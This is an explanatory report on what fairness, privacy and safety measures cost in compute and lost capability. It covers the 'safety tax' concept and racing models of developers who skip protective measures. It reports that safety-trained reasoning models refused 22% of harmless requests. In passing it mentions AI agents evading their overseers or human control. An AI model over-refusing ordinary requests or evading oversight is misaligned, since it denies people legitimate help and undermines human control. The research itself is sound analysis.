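The model has already produced the scores needed to compute the gap, so the penalty adds only a little arithmetic. The amount depends on the number of outputs rather than the number of parameters, so its relative overhead should shrink as models grow. Other versions need more compute. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts each person's group from the main model's output or internal features, and trains the main model to make those predictions fail. Some penalties compare every pair of examples in a batch, so doubling the batch quadruples the comparisons. The developer also has to choose the penalty's weight, λ, usually by training with several values.

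Changing the outputs requires no retraining. The lender runs the finished model once over a labelled sample and picks a cut-off for each group. To apply the cut-offs, the lender needs to know every future applicant's group.

*Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) divides methods for removing stereotypes from language models into projection-based and training-based ones. Projection finds a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to, say, gender, and subtracts it. The subtraction takes about 16,000 operations for a vector of 4,096 numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion operations to process a token, so projection at one layer adds about a millionth to the compute. Training-based methods run the model over additional text and update it.

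Developers can also use ordinary post-training to reduce bias. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the less biased answer in each pair as better, and train the model towards it. The extra compute goes into generating the answers, scoring them and updating the model, and much of it is a joint cost with other post-training.

### Timings on small models

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, timed seven bias mitigation algorithms against plain training on small tabular datasets. The table below gives some of their results on three US census datasets, with the overhead in brackets.

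| Method | Adult | KDDCensus | ACS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 min 40 s | 6 min 45 s | 13 min 40 s |
| Demographic parity penalty (DiffDP) | 1 min 40 s (0%) | 6 min 50 s (1%) | 13 min 45 s (1%) |
| Adversarial training (AdvDebias) | 1 min 40 s (0%) | 6 min 50 s (1%) | 13 min 40 s (0%) |
| Equalised odds penalty (DiffEOdd) | 1 min 45 s (5%) | 10 min 40 s (58%) | 15 min 40 s (15%) |
| Pairwise comparison penalty (HSIC) | 2 min (20%) | 10 min 5 s (49%) | 16 min 20 s (20%) |

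The two penalties on group gaps need nearly the same arithmetic, yet on KDDCensus one added 1% and the other 58%. The difference probably comes from the code, and it is a large percentage because the models are tiny, so it would be a mistake to apply the 58% to a language model.

The search for good settings affects compute more than these differences do. Ganesh and colleagues found that most of the algorithms could reach similar results when tuned, and that a method that looked best under one setting often lost its lead under another. A developer that tries ten values of λ trains ten models, so even the 1% method takes about ten times the compute of one plain run. The relative increase is smaller if the developer would have run a search for the plain model anyway. *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization* warns that searches for models that are both fair and accurate can use a lot of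 energy on large datasets, and proposes doing part of the search on small subsets of the data.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, deliberately spend compute on a second training run to avoid the search. Their method, TAB, works as follows:

1. Train a helper model and record its loss on every example throughout training.
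2. Within each class, split the examples into two clusters by their loss histories. The smaller cluster tends to contain the examples that break a misleading pattern, such as a waterbird photographed on land.
3. Repeat examples from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged data.

On 40,000 small images of coloured digits, TAB took up to about 2.5 times as long as plain training. Part of the extra time comes from training a helper model, and part from repeating examples, which can at most double the size of the training set. Just Train Twice, which also trains twice, took 14.8 times as long as TAB in total, including the search it needed over its settings.

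TAB, which uses a second training run, raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 45% to 56% on bird photographs and from 35% to 40% on celebrity faces. A method that used labels showing each image's group reached 69% and 86%, although TAB did better on the artificial digit tasks.

Energy use follows the same pattern. De Martino, Voria and colleagues ran 3,360 experiments with six bias mitigation algorithms on four datasets for *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability of ML-enabled Systems*. Exponentiated Gradient Reduction improved fairness the most, but it and Grid Search Reduction used significantly more energy than the others. Both retrain an ordinary classifier many times with different weights on the examples. Grid Search sometimes made fairness worse when the researchers considered several protected characteristics at once, so a developer can use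 the extra energy without improving fairness.

Fairness measures can also reduce accuracy. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria et al., 2025) defines cost as lost performance and tests eight ordinary engineering practices on five datasets. Repeating examples from smaller classes and filling in missing values gave a good balance of fairness and performance. The gains depended on the domain, with significant improvements on credit data and none on income data.

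There is little evidence beyond these studies. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that work on the cost of training for group and individual fairness together is "remarkably scarce". Of the 15 methods they tabulate, four have no cost information, and several others have only a description such as "expensive". One adversarial method took an estimated 45 to 60 minutes on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records. Ganesh and colleagues' plain models learned the same dataset in 30 seconds, but the hardware and settings differed, so the ratio is only a rough sign of how much the choice of method can matter.

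### Frontier models

Training a frontier model twice to remove a bias would double the compute of the final run. For GPT-4, that would have added about $40 million, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate. This added cost is a strong reason to remove bias in post-training instead.

Developers publish the results of fairness work but not the compute it uses. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 include scores on the BBQ bias benchmark, but not the compute used for those tests or for post-training against bias. Anthropic's 6% figure covers safety work as a whole.

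An outsider can still estimate the size of a typical job. Suppose the developer of a 13-billion-parameter model like Noor writes 100,000 prompts that probe for stereotypes. The model produces two answers of 500 tokens to each prompt, which makes 100 million tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, reading it with a judge model of the same size takes another two, and training on it takes six:

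C = 10 × 13 billion × 100 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is 0.11% of Noor's pretraining compute. It would cost under $100 at the prices and utilisation used earlier for the Noor run, or a few hundred dollars if post-training used the chips less efficiently. Fifty rounds of trial and error would raise the overhead to 5.5%.

### Is the cost mostly in data and labels?

People who work on fairness often claim that most of its cost comes from data, labelling and evaluation rather than compute. The Noor example supports this if humans judge the comparisons. At an assumed $1 per comparison, 100,000 judgements would cost $100,000, more than the compute for Noor's pretraining run. A model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times the compute for the same job, or about $1,600 to $7,300, but the labels would still cost $100,000.

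The claim is weaker for reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. At 10,000 tokens per answer, compute for that larger model would cost roughly $31,000 to $147,000, about as much as the labels. The claim does not hold if a judge model replaces the human labellers, because compute then makes up nearly all of the marginal cost.

Balanced training text can cost far more than labels. The fairness step imagined earlier, which gives the Noor model another 1.5 billion tokens (very roughly a billion words), would take $140 to $660 of compute. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) uses an illustrative price of $0.003 a word for text in a rarely used language, three times its price for a common one. At that price the text would cost about $3 million. A developer that can collect existing text from the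 web would pay much less, so the comparison applies mainly to text that somebody has to write or record.

Chaintreau and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market where sellers decide how much data to produce about each group, and the marketplace can require balance across groups. In a small market, the requirement can drive sellers out, leaving even the groups it was meant to help with less data. In a large and growing market, the cost of the requirement shrinks towards zero as a share of what buyers and sellers gain. The model contains no measurements. It also assumes that data about one group doesn't improve predictions for another, which Chaintreau and colleagues suggest overstates the cost of fairness. The overstatement could be considerable for language models, because much of what they learn in one language carries over to others.

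### Cheaper evaluation and what it changes

Running a bias test takes little compute. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues ran three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on about 2,000 questions from the bias benchmark BBQ and a similar number from a version with images. A full run used 0.18 to 0.75 kilowatt-hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The longest took two and a half hours, which would cost less than $8 even at $3 per chip-hour. These figures leave out the judge model that scored the reasoning in each answer. The complete BBQ has over 58,000 questions, so running all of them would take about 29 times as long and cost about $200.

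Developers repeat such tests throughout development, which gives them a reason to look for savings. El Kady and colleagues checked whether cheaper versions of the tests led to the same conclusions:

- Processing more questions at once changed accuracy by at most 0.35 percentage points and used less energy in five of six cases.
- Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits rather than 16 barely changed accuracy, but it used 1.8 to 4.3 times as much energy.
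- Storing them in 4 bits lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.1 points in five of six cases.
- Using half the questions halved the energy and moved average accuracy by at most 1.3 points.
- Using about an eighth of the questions made the results depend much more on which questions remained.

In the 4-bit results, one model's bias score on BBQ improved while its accuracy fell by 7 points. Nearly all of the loss came from questions that contained the answer, where accuracy fell by 14.4 points. A developer that tracked only the bias score would have wrongly concluded that the model had become fairer. For the other two models, most of the damage was on the ambiguous questions.

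A full run costs a few dollars, and larger batches are a safer way to save money, so there is little reason to accept this risk. The expensive part of evaluation is the human work of creating the test. Researchers built BBQ by hand, and a developer that wants to test for bias in another country or language needs people who know the relevant stereotypes.

### Why the two overheads don't simply add

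Suppose a fairness method trains a model twice, and differential privacy multiplies the compute of each run by 26.5, as it did for VaultGemma compared with Gemma 3 1B. The total is 53 times the baseline, because both runs use the same people's data and so both have to be private. Adding the overheads of 100% and 2,550% would give only 27.5 times. The two runs' privacy budgets also add up, so the developer has to accept a weaker guarantee or add more noise to each run.

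Repeating examples from a small group creates a similar problem. Each repeat weakens the DP guarantee for the person in the example, so the people the developer is trying to serve better would get the least privacy.

DP can make a model less fair, as Ramesh and colleagues warned. Take a DP-SGD batch of 1,000 examples, 10 of them from a small group. If each example's gradient is clipped to a maximum length C, those 10 can contribute at most 10C to the total gradient and the other 990 up to 990C, but the noise is equally large for both. Clipping can widen the gap because, as the model learns the majority's patterns, the majority's gradients become short enough to avoid being clipped, while the small group's stay long and lose more. When data is scarce, extra compute may not fix this. The developer would need more data from the small group, so the cost of fairness would again fall on data collection.

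Data collection is also where privacy and fairness conflict most directly. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that most mitigation methods assume the developer knows everyone's sensitive attributes, such as race or sex, and that this is rarely true. Collecting this information creates a new privacy risk.

Fairness measures can change how much a model leaks about its training data, but researchers disagree about whether they increase or reduce the leakage. Chang and Shokri found that fairer models were easier targets for membership inference, an attack that works out whether a person's record was in the training data. Their evidence came mostly from decision trees, a simple kind of model. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained more than 400 face-image classifiers and found that the fairer ones resisted existing attacks better.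 The fairness methods had lowered the models' confidence on most training examples and removed some of the sensitive information from their internal features, which left less information for the attacks to use.

Tian and colleagues then found an attack that compares a biased model with its corrected replacement. Fairness training tends to raise prediction scores for some groups in the training data and lower them for others, while scores for people outside the data show no such split. An attacker can use these gaps to infer whether someone's data was used in training, and to infer attributes such as gender. A company that leaves the old version available after releasing the new one makes this comparison easy. Withdrawing the old version takes no compute, but it doesn't help if people have already downloaded the model or saved its predictions.

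## The safety tax and whether privacy and fairness belong to it

A developer that skips differential privacy or training to reduce bias saves compute, or gets a more capable model for the same compute. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, call this kind of difference the safety tax or alignment tax. The researchers who introduced the term were mainly worried about powerful AI systems pursuing aims that nobody wanted, so it isn't obvious that the term covers the compute used for privacy and fairness measures.

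### Where the term came from

According to the online essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. Christiano described the field in a conference talk and posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). His main slide divided making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a comment that the tax appeared only under alignment. In this early version, the tax covered making a system that tries to do what people want, and making the system good at it was a separate job.

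*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum used by alignment researchers, describes the tax as the extra developer time, extra compute or lower performance that comes with aligning an AI system. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system would make it useless. Christiano's two responses were to make developers willing to accept the tax and to reduce it.

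An early measurement showed that the safety tax can be negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested a prompt that steered models towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. The prompt made small models much worse at coding problems, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

Later writers widened the term. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines the safety tax as any cost, monetary or not, that may be required to ensure a system is safe. Its example of a prohibitive tax is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. That would prevent a catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to give up so much capability.

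### Extra compute or lost capability

The tax has two exact forms. The first compares safe and unsafe systems with the same capability:

tax = (compute for the safe system − compute for the unsafe system) ÷ compute for the unsafe system

The second compares systems that use the same compute:

tax = capability of the unsafe system − capability of the safe system

The safety tax can be measured as lost capability or as extra compute. Both measures need a fixed level of safety, since a developer can always lower the tax by accepting more risk. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) includes this condition and converts lost capability into the training compute needed to make up for it. If a model's test score rises by 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, making up a 1-point loss takes 58% more compute (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58), and making up a 7-point loss takes about 25 times as much compute.

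The conversion fails if more compute can't restore the lost capability, as happens when private models reach the limit set by their data and privacy budget. The first form of the tax then has no finite value, so only the second is usable.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests measuring the performance a model loses to alignment by the extra inference compute needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. Leike separates this performance tax from the cost of developing the aligned model and from the delay before release.

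*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax without reference to compute. It assumes that a model represents safety and capability as directions in its internal vectors, and it defines the tax rate as the squared overlap between them. The rate is zero if the safety direction is at right angles to everything the model uses for capability, and 25% if the angle is 60 degrees. This could help explain why the tax is higher for some models than others, but the rate can't be converted into a developer's costs.

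### A measured case

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability reasoning models lose in safety training. For *Safety Tax*, they took s1.1-32B, which other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. They then tested the models on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful prompts.

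| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Each round of safety training took less than 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $6 at $3 per chip-hour. But the model lost 7 points of accuracy with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. Nearly all of the safety tax was therefore lost accuracy, which a FLOP count does not include.

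The loss depended on the model as well as the data. SafeChain lowered the science score of a model based on DeepSeek's R1 by only 1 point, though it also did less to reduce that model's harmful answers. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues guessed that the DeepSeek model lost little because SafeChain's text came from a related model and resembled its own output.

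Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that guess by having a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the same reasoning model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%. The rewritten examples also led to a slightly lower score on the safety tests, 96.3% instead of 99.5%, so part of the reduction in the tax may come from accepting a little more risk.

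Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* to have effectively eliminated the tax. They train on safety and reasoning together and compute a separate update for each. When the two conflict, their method removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For example, if the reasoning update is (1, 0) and the safety update is (−3, 4), the safety update becomes (0, 4). The method also picks the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so that less of the safety update is removed.

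| Model size | Average capability, before → after | Average safety, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

These results are impressive, but the tax hasn't gone away. In a separate test, the trained model refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with less than 5% before training. Sun and colleagues define the tax as lost performance on reasoning tasks, so they don't count false refusals. Their formula also treats any gain in capability as a tax of zero, whereas *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the new score from the old one, so a gain appears as a negative tax. Bias training could also leave a model's test scores unchanged but make it refuse ordinary questions about religion or ethnicity, which Sun and colleagues' definition would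 miss too.

### A tax that changes as models improve

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as a function rather than a single percentage, which would suggest that the tax stays the same as AI advances. If C is the total investment in a technology's capability and S(C) is the investment in safety needed to avoid disaster at that level, the tax is S(C) ÷ C.

Some problems have a solution that keeps working at low cost. If the research costs $10 million once, the safety tax is 10% when capability investment is $100 million and 0.1% when it is $10 billion. Other problems are ongoing, like computer security, where new systems bring new weaknesses and safety spending keeps growing with capability investment. Many problems are a mixture.

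Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to start low, because weak technologies need little protection, and to peak while researchers are still working out how to make stronger ones safe. It should then settle at the level needed to apply finished methods. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the tax's long-run level. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage, but one at which safety needs a thousand times as much investment as capability would take very serious coordination.

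Filtering personal data and labelling answers for bias take a shrinking share of total cost as models grow. Training with differential privacy may take a growing share, but nobody has published a run anywhere near frontier scale to test this.

Safety also comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing a separate curve for each level of risk. In differential privacy, each value of ε would have its own curve, and a developer could lower its tax by choosing a larger ε, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee. The approach is limited because neither capability nor safety is a single quantity, and some safety work can't start until a certain capability exists.

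### Paying the tax on a few tasks

A developer may not have to pay the tax on everything its systems do. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that competitors without them will undercut the developer, assumes a uniform tax. If catastrophic risk lies in a small fraction of tasks, the developer can save the expensive treatment for those. The average overhead is:

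overhead = share of tasks × (cost multiple − 1)

Treatment that uses 100 times as much compute on 0.1% of tasks adds 9.9% to the total. In one of Leike's examples, a model writes four answers for 10% of its tasks. Leike gives the tax as 40%, but by the formula it is 30%, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway.

The result depends heavily on how well the developer picks the tasks. If it can't tell which 0.1% are dangerous and, as a precaution, treats 1% as if they were, the overhead rises from 9.9% to 99%. A reader in the post's LessWrong thread asked what the "top" tasks were ranked by and pointed out that developers already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen replied that those classifiers mainly block dangerous requests, whereas he meant important work, such as changes to a company's main database, where a mistake would do great damage. He accepts that concentrating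 safeguards on a few tasks fails if risk is spread across many of them.

Privacy risk depends more on the data than on the task. A developer that applies differential privacy only when fine-tuning on medical records is already concentrating the safety tax on sensitive data, although the pretraining text stays unprotected. The cost of fairness measures is harder to concentrate. A biased hiring model does harm through thousands of routine decisions, none of which looks critical, so the developer would have to target whole areas of use, such as hiring or lending.

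### Which unsafe system?

The definition of the tax compares a safe system with an unsafe one, but there are many ways to be unsafe. VaultGemma's overhead ranged from over 220% to 2,550% depending on the baseline, and the law adds a further complication. Imagine a developer whose privacy and fairness measures bring a training run to 150 units of compute:

| Baseline | Compute | Tax on the 150-unit run | What the figure measures |
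|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful run with no protection | 100 | 50% | The whole burden of protection, including legal duties |
| Run that meets the legal minimum | 120 | 25% | What the developer adds voluntarily |
| Run that follows best practice | 125 | 20% | The disadvantage against careful rivals |

A company that complains about regulation will prefer a figure that includes the compute the law requires, and one that wants credit for going beyond the law will prefer a figure that counts only the compute above the legal minimum. That minimum also differs between countries, and an unlawful run may be a realistic comparison if some rivals ignore the law without penalty.

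The safety tax also depends on a baseline that can change. If every careful developer adopts the measures in the 150-unit run, 150 units becomes best practice and the tax measured against it falls to zero, even though developers use as much extra compute as before. That is good news for anyone worried about competition, but it doesn't reduce total compute.

The same thing happens in Huang and colleagues' data. Safety training with SafeChain lowers the reasoning model's accuracy by 7 points. The final model is still 16 points better at reasoning than the original Qwen model, but it gives harmful answers nearly twice as often. Reasoning training created much of the danger that safety training then had to remove, so the 7-point loss could reasonably count as part of the tradeoff for better reasoning.

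### Splitting joint costs

A joint cost is one that produces both protection and capability. Suppose a developer could run a round of post-training purely to reduce bias using 60 units of compute, or purely to improve the model's answers using 80. A combined round that does both uses 100, because the two share prompts and generated text.

The incremental method counts the compute that each purpose adds to a round already run for the other. Bias reduction adds 100 − 80 = 20 units to a round the developer would have run anyway. Capability adds 100 − 60 = 40 units to a round run for bias reduction. These increments total 60 of the 100 units, so the method leaves 40 unassigned.

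The Shapley method, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides up the whole cost. It calculates what each purpose adds in every possible order and takes the average:

- Bias reduction costs 60 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 40.
- Capability costs 80 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 60.

The Shapley shares add up to 100, so Shapley is better for accounts in which every unit must appear exactly once. It is worse for predicting behaviour, because a developer that drops the bias work saves 20 units, not 40. The safety tax is meant to show how tempting it is to skip protection, so the incremental figure is usually the right one.

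Shapley shares also depend on how many purposes the accountant lists. Suppose the 60-unit protective round reduces both bias and leaks of personal data, and the accountant lists these as separate purposes. Each is then assigned 23.3 units, so protection's total rises from 40 to 46.7 even though the work is the same. The incremental cost of the two together is still 20.

Both methods need figures that developers rarely have. The developer in this example runs only the combined round and has to estimate what the other two would cost. With three purposes, the methods need costs for seven combinations, and with five, 31.

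### Four hard cases

Removing duplicate text protects privacy and saves compute. If a developer would do it anyway to avoid wasting tokens, the privacy adds no cost. A Shapley split would credit privacy with half the saving, which is too much when the developer didn't need privacy as a reason. But if the developer wants to repeat its best documents, as Google did for VaultGemma, and removes the copies only to protect privacy, the model may be worse, and any lost capability is a safety tax.

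Training on human feedback is harder to classify. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used people's judgements to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The two main training stages took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, an overhead of 1.8%. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, including staff and human labellers.

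Most spending on training with human feedback looks like spending on capability. Leike reports that people preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so a commercial developer would train on feedback even if it cared nothing about safety. The safety tax is only what the protective part adds, such as extra comparisons that mark biased answers as worse, plus any loss of usefulness from refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI also saw lower scores on some tests of question answering and translation, but removed most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the feedback training.

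The overhead of differentially private (DP) training is the simplest to allocate. Its clipping and noise protect privacy and do nothing for capability, so all of the overhead is incremental. More compute often can't recover the lost performance, so the tax should be reported as the performance lost at equal compute, along with the value of ε.

The tax from legally required filtering is zero when measured against a run that meets the legal minimum, and small but positive when measured against an unlawful run. A developer that filters more strictly than the law requires should count only the additional filtering as its voluntary tax. If the filter also removes spam, some of the cost of that additional filtering is a joint cost.

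### The argument for including privacy and fairness

The argument that privacy and fairness overhead belongs to the safety tax goes like this:

1. The safety tax is any extra cost or lost performance needed to make an AI system safe.
2. A system that reveals private information or treats people unfairly is not safe.
3. Preventing these harms takes extra compute or reduces capability.
4. The compute comes from the same budget as capability work.
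5. Developers therefore have the same temptation to skip these measures as any other safety measure.

Differential privacy (DP) adds to the compute cost of development, but measures like removing duplicates don't. It is also hard to deny that privacy and fairness measures compete with performance for the same compute, since a chip can't do both jobs at once. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models this trade-off by having rival developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Developers may be tempted to underspend on privacy and fairness as they are on safety, but how similar the temptations are depends partly on who bears the harm.

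The second premise is the weak point because almost any fault can be called unsafe. An airline's chatbot that gives the wrong baggage rules harms customers, and fixing it takes compute from the same budget. If every such fix counts toward the safety tax, the tax includes all the compute needed to make a good product.

A defender of counting privacy and fairness can reply that "safety" is already used this broadly. One of the harmful questions in Huang and colleagues' study asks for a swear word in Spanish. If refusing that request counts as safety, it would be odd to exclude protecting someone's medical records. This is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally be a reason to use the term more strictly.

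### The argument for keeping them separate

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the concept:

1. The safety tax is useful because it shows what it costs to avoid one kind of danger, that of capable AI systems acting against people's intentions.
2. Privacy and fairness failures are mostly a different kind of harm.
3. They need different remedies, so spending on one does little for the other.
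4. The law often requires privacy and fairness measures already, so developers have less choice about paying.
5. A combined figure would therefore hide the cost that the concept was meant to show.

Christiano's slide supports the first premise, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) supports the second. The paper distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence, where a system is in some sense too capable, from harms caused by incompetence, where a system is bad at some task. A lending model that rejects reliable borrowers from one group is making mistakes, and a better model might make fewer, whereas a system that evades human control becomes more dangerous as it improves.

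The same paper accepts, though, that failures of social judgement can come from either source. A model that works out someone's illness from their messages and uses it to manipulate them causes a privacy harm by misusing a real skill.

The legal premise is the weakest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that conventional models of R&D treat safety testing as regulatory friction, a fixed cost or a delay, and contrasts this with a race to build human-level AI. Privacy compliance looks much more like friction. But a cost required by law can still be a safety tax. The law changes the baseline and the temptation to skip a measure, but it doesn't change what the measure protects against. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses "alignment tax" for the cost of building systems that follow the law, and "alignment subsidy" for cases where lower legal liability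 more than offsets that cost. Governments can also require measures against catastrophic risks, and the cost of those measures would still be a safety tax.

The strongest reason to keep the figures apart is that the risks mostly need different remedies. If a developer spent an extra $100 million on differential privacy and cut its research on controlling AI agents by the same amount, a combined safety tax would stay the same. The risk of losing control of an agent would probably rise, though, because the noise that differential privacy adds to gradients does not stop an agent from evading its overseers. Some remedies overlap, such as a data filter that removes home addresses and weapons instructions in one pass, but developers can treat those as joint costs.

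The argument for inclusion is right that both formulas, the choice of baseline and the rules for joint costs work as well for privacy and fairness as for alignment. But the totals mean different things, as the argument against inclusion holds. Privacy and fairness should therefore each have their own tax, measured the same way as the safety tax and reported beside it, with an explicit rule for splitting work that serves more than one purpose.

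## How extra cost affects competition between developers

A developer that bears the extra cost alone falls behind its rivals. Economists have built several models of how developers respond to this competitive pressure, most of them about catastrophes that would hit every company at once. Privacy breaches and unfair treatment mostly hurt people outside the company, so developers face different incentives.

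### Turning overhead into delay

Frontier compute grows so fast that a developer can often make up for an overhead by waiting for more chips. Let t be the overhead as a fraction, so that 10% is 0.1, and let g be the factor by which frontier compute grows each year. A developer that pays t gets only 1 ÷ (1 + t) as much useful compute from its chips as a rival that doesn't. It reaches the rival's present level once its own total has grown by a factor of 1 + t, which takes:

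delay in years = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g)

With an overhead of 100% and fivefold annual growth, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43 years, or 157 days, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Overhead | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 25 days | 50 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 183 days | 1 year |
| 300% | 314 days | 1 year | 2 years |

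A growth factor of 4 to 5 a year for training compute looks reasonable for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of final training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar also buys more compute each year. If chips lose 28% of their value in a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, a dollar buys about 1.39 times as much compute a year later, and 3.5 × 1.39 is about 4.9. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of racing AI companies, assumes a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same overhead would cause a longer delay, because the developer would wait longer for its extra chips.

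By this formula, most fairness work causes very little delay. The round of bias training worked out earlier for the Noor model used 0.11% as much compute as pretraining, a delay of about six hours at fivefold growth. Fifty rounds would use 5.5%, a delay of 12 days.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that more compute can restore the lost performance, which is not true under differential privacy (DP). VaultGemma used 26.5 times as much compute as Gemma 3 1B, equivalent to a delay of about two years if compute grows fivefold a year, but it was still the weaker model. Once private training reaches the limit set by its data and privacy budget, the delay depends on how quickly the developer can collect data from more people or whether the developer accepts a weaker privacy guarantee.

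The estimated delay also depends on the baseline. If a measure doubles the compute of a stage that uses 5% of the developer's total, t is 0.05 and the delay is 11 days, compared with 157 days if it doubled the total. A six-week privacy review delays a release by up to six weeks, however fast compute grows.

The formula also assumes that a developer has had the overhead for a long time. A developer that takes on the overhead today starts level with its rivals and falls behind gradually. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research compute at the start of an 18-month race finishes in 22.1 months, a loss of 4.1 months. The formula gives a loss of six months at the same fourfold growth, and the loss in Gan's model would approach that figure over a much longer race.

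### Why rivals skip a measure that both want

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the basic racing model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it and describes how it works. Each team chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. If a disaster follows, every team gets nothing. For n similar teams, the expected payoff of each is:

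payoff = S × [1/n + (1 − e) × (n − 1)/n]

S is the expected chance of avoiding disaster, and e measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and its payoff is S. At e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, so with two teams the payoff is half of S. A team that cares a lot about winning has a reason to trade some safety for speed, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

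An example with two developers shows how extra cost can affect competition. It uses the contest from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), in which each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the two developers' combined performance. Performance grows with the square root of compute, as in one of the paper's illustrations, but the other numbers are invented. The developers have equal compute and compete for a prize worth 100. A protective measure has a compute overhead of 100% and cuts the chance that a developer causes a disaster from 10% to 2%. A disaster caused by either developer destroys the prize.

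1. If only one developer adopts the measure, its useful compute halves, and its performance falls to 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71 of its rival's.
2. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 0.71 ÷ 1.71 = 41.4%.
3. The chance that neither developer causes a disaster rises from 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% to 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%.
4. Its expected payoff is therefore 100 × 41.4% × 88.2% = 36.5. If it had skipped the measure too, it would have expected 100 × 50% × 81% = 40.5.

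The developer's payoff in each of the four cases is:

| | Rival skips the measure | Rival adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips it | 40.5 | 51.7 |
| Developer adopts it | 36.5 | 48.0 |

Each developer does better by skipping the measure, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and expect 40.5 each. If both adopted it, each would expect 48.0, but neither can bring that about alone.

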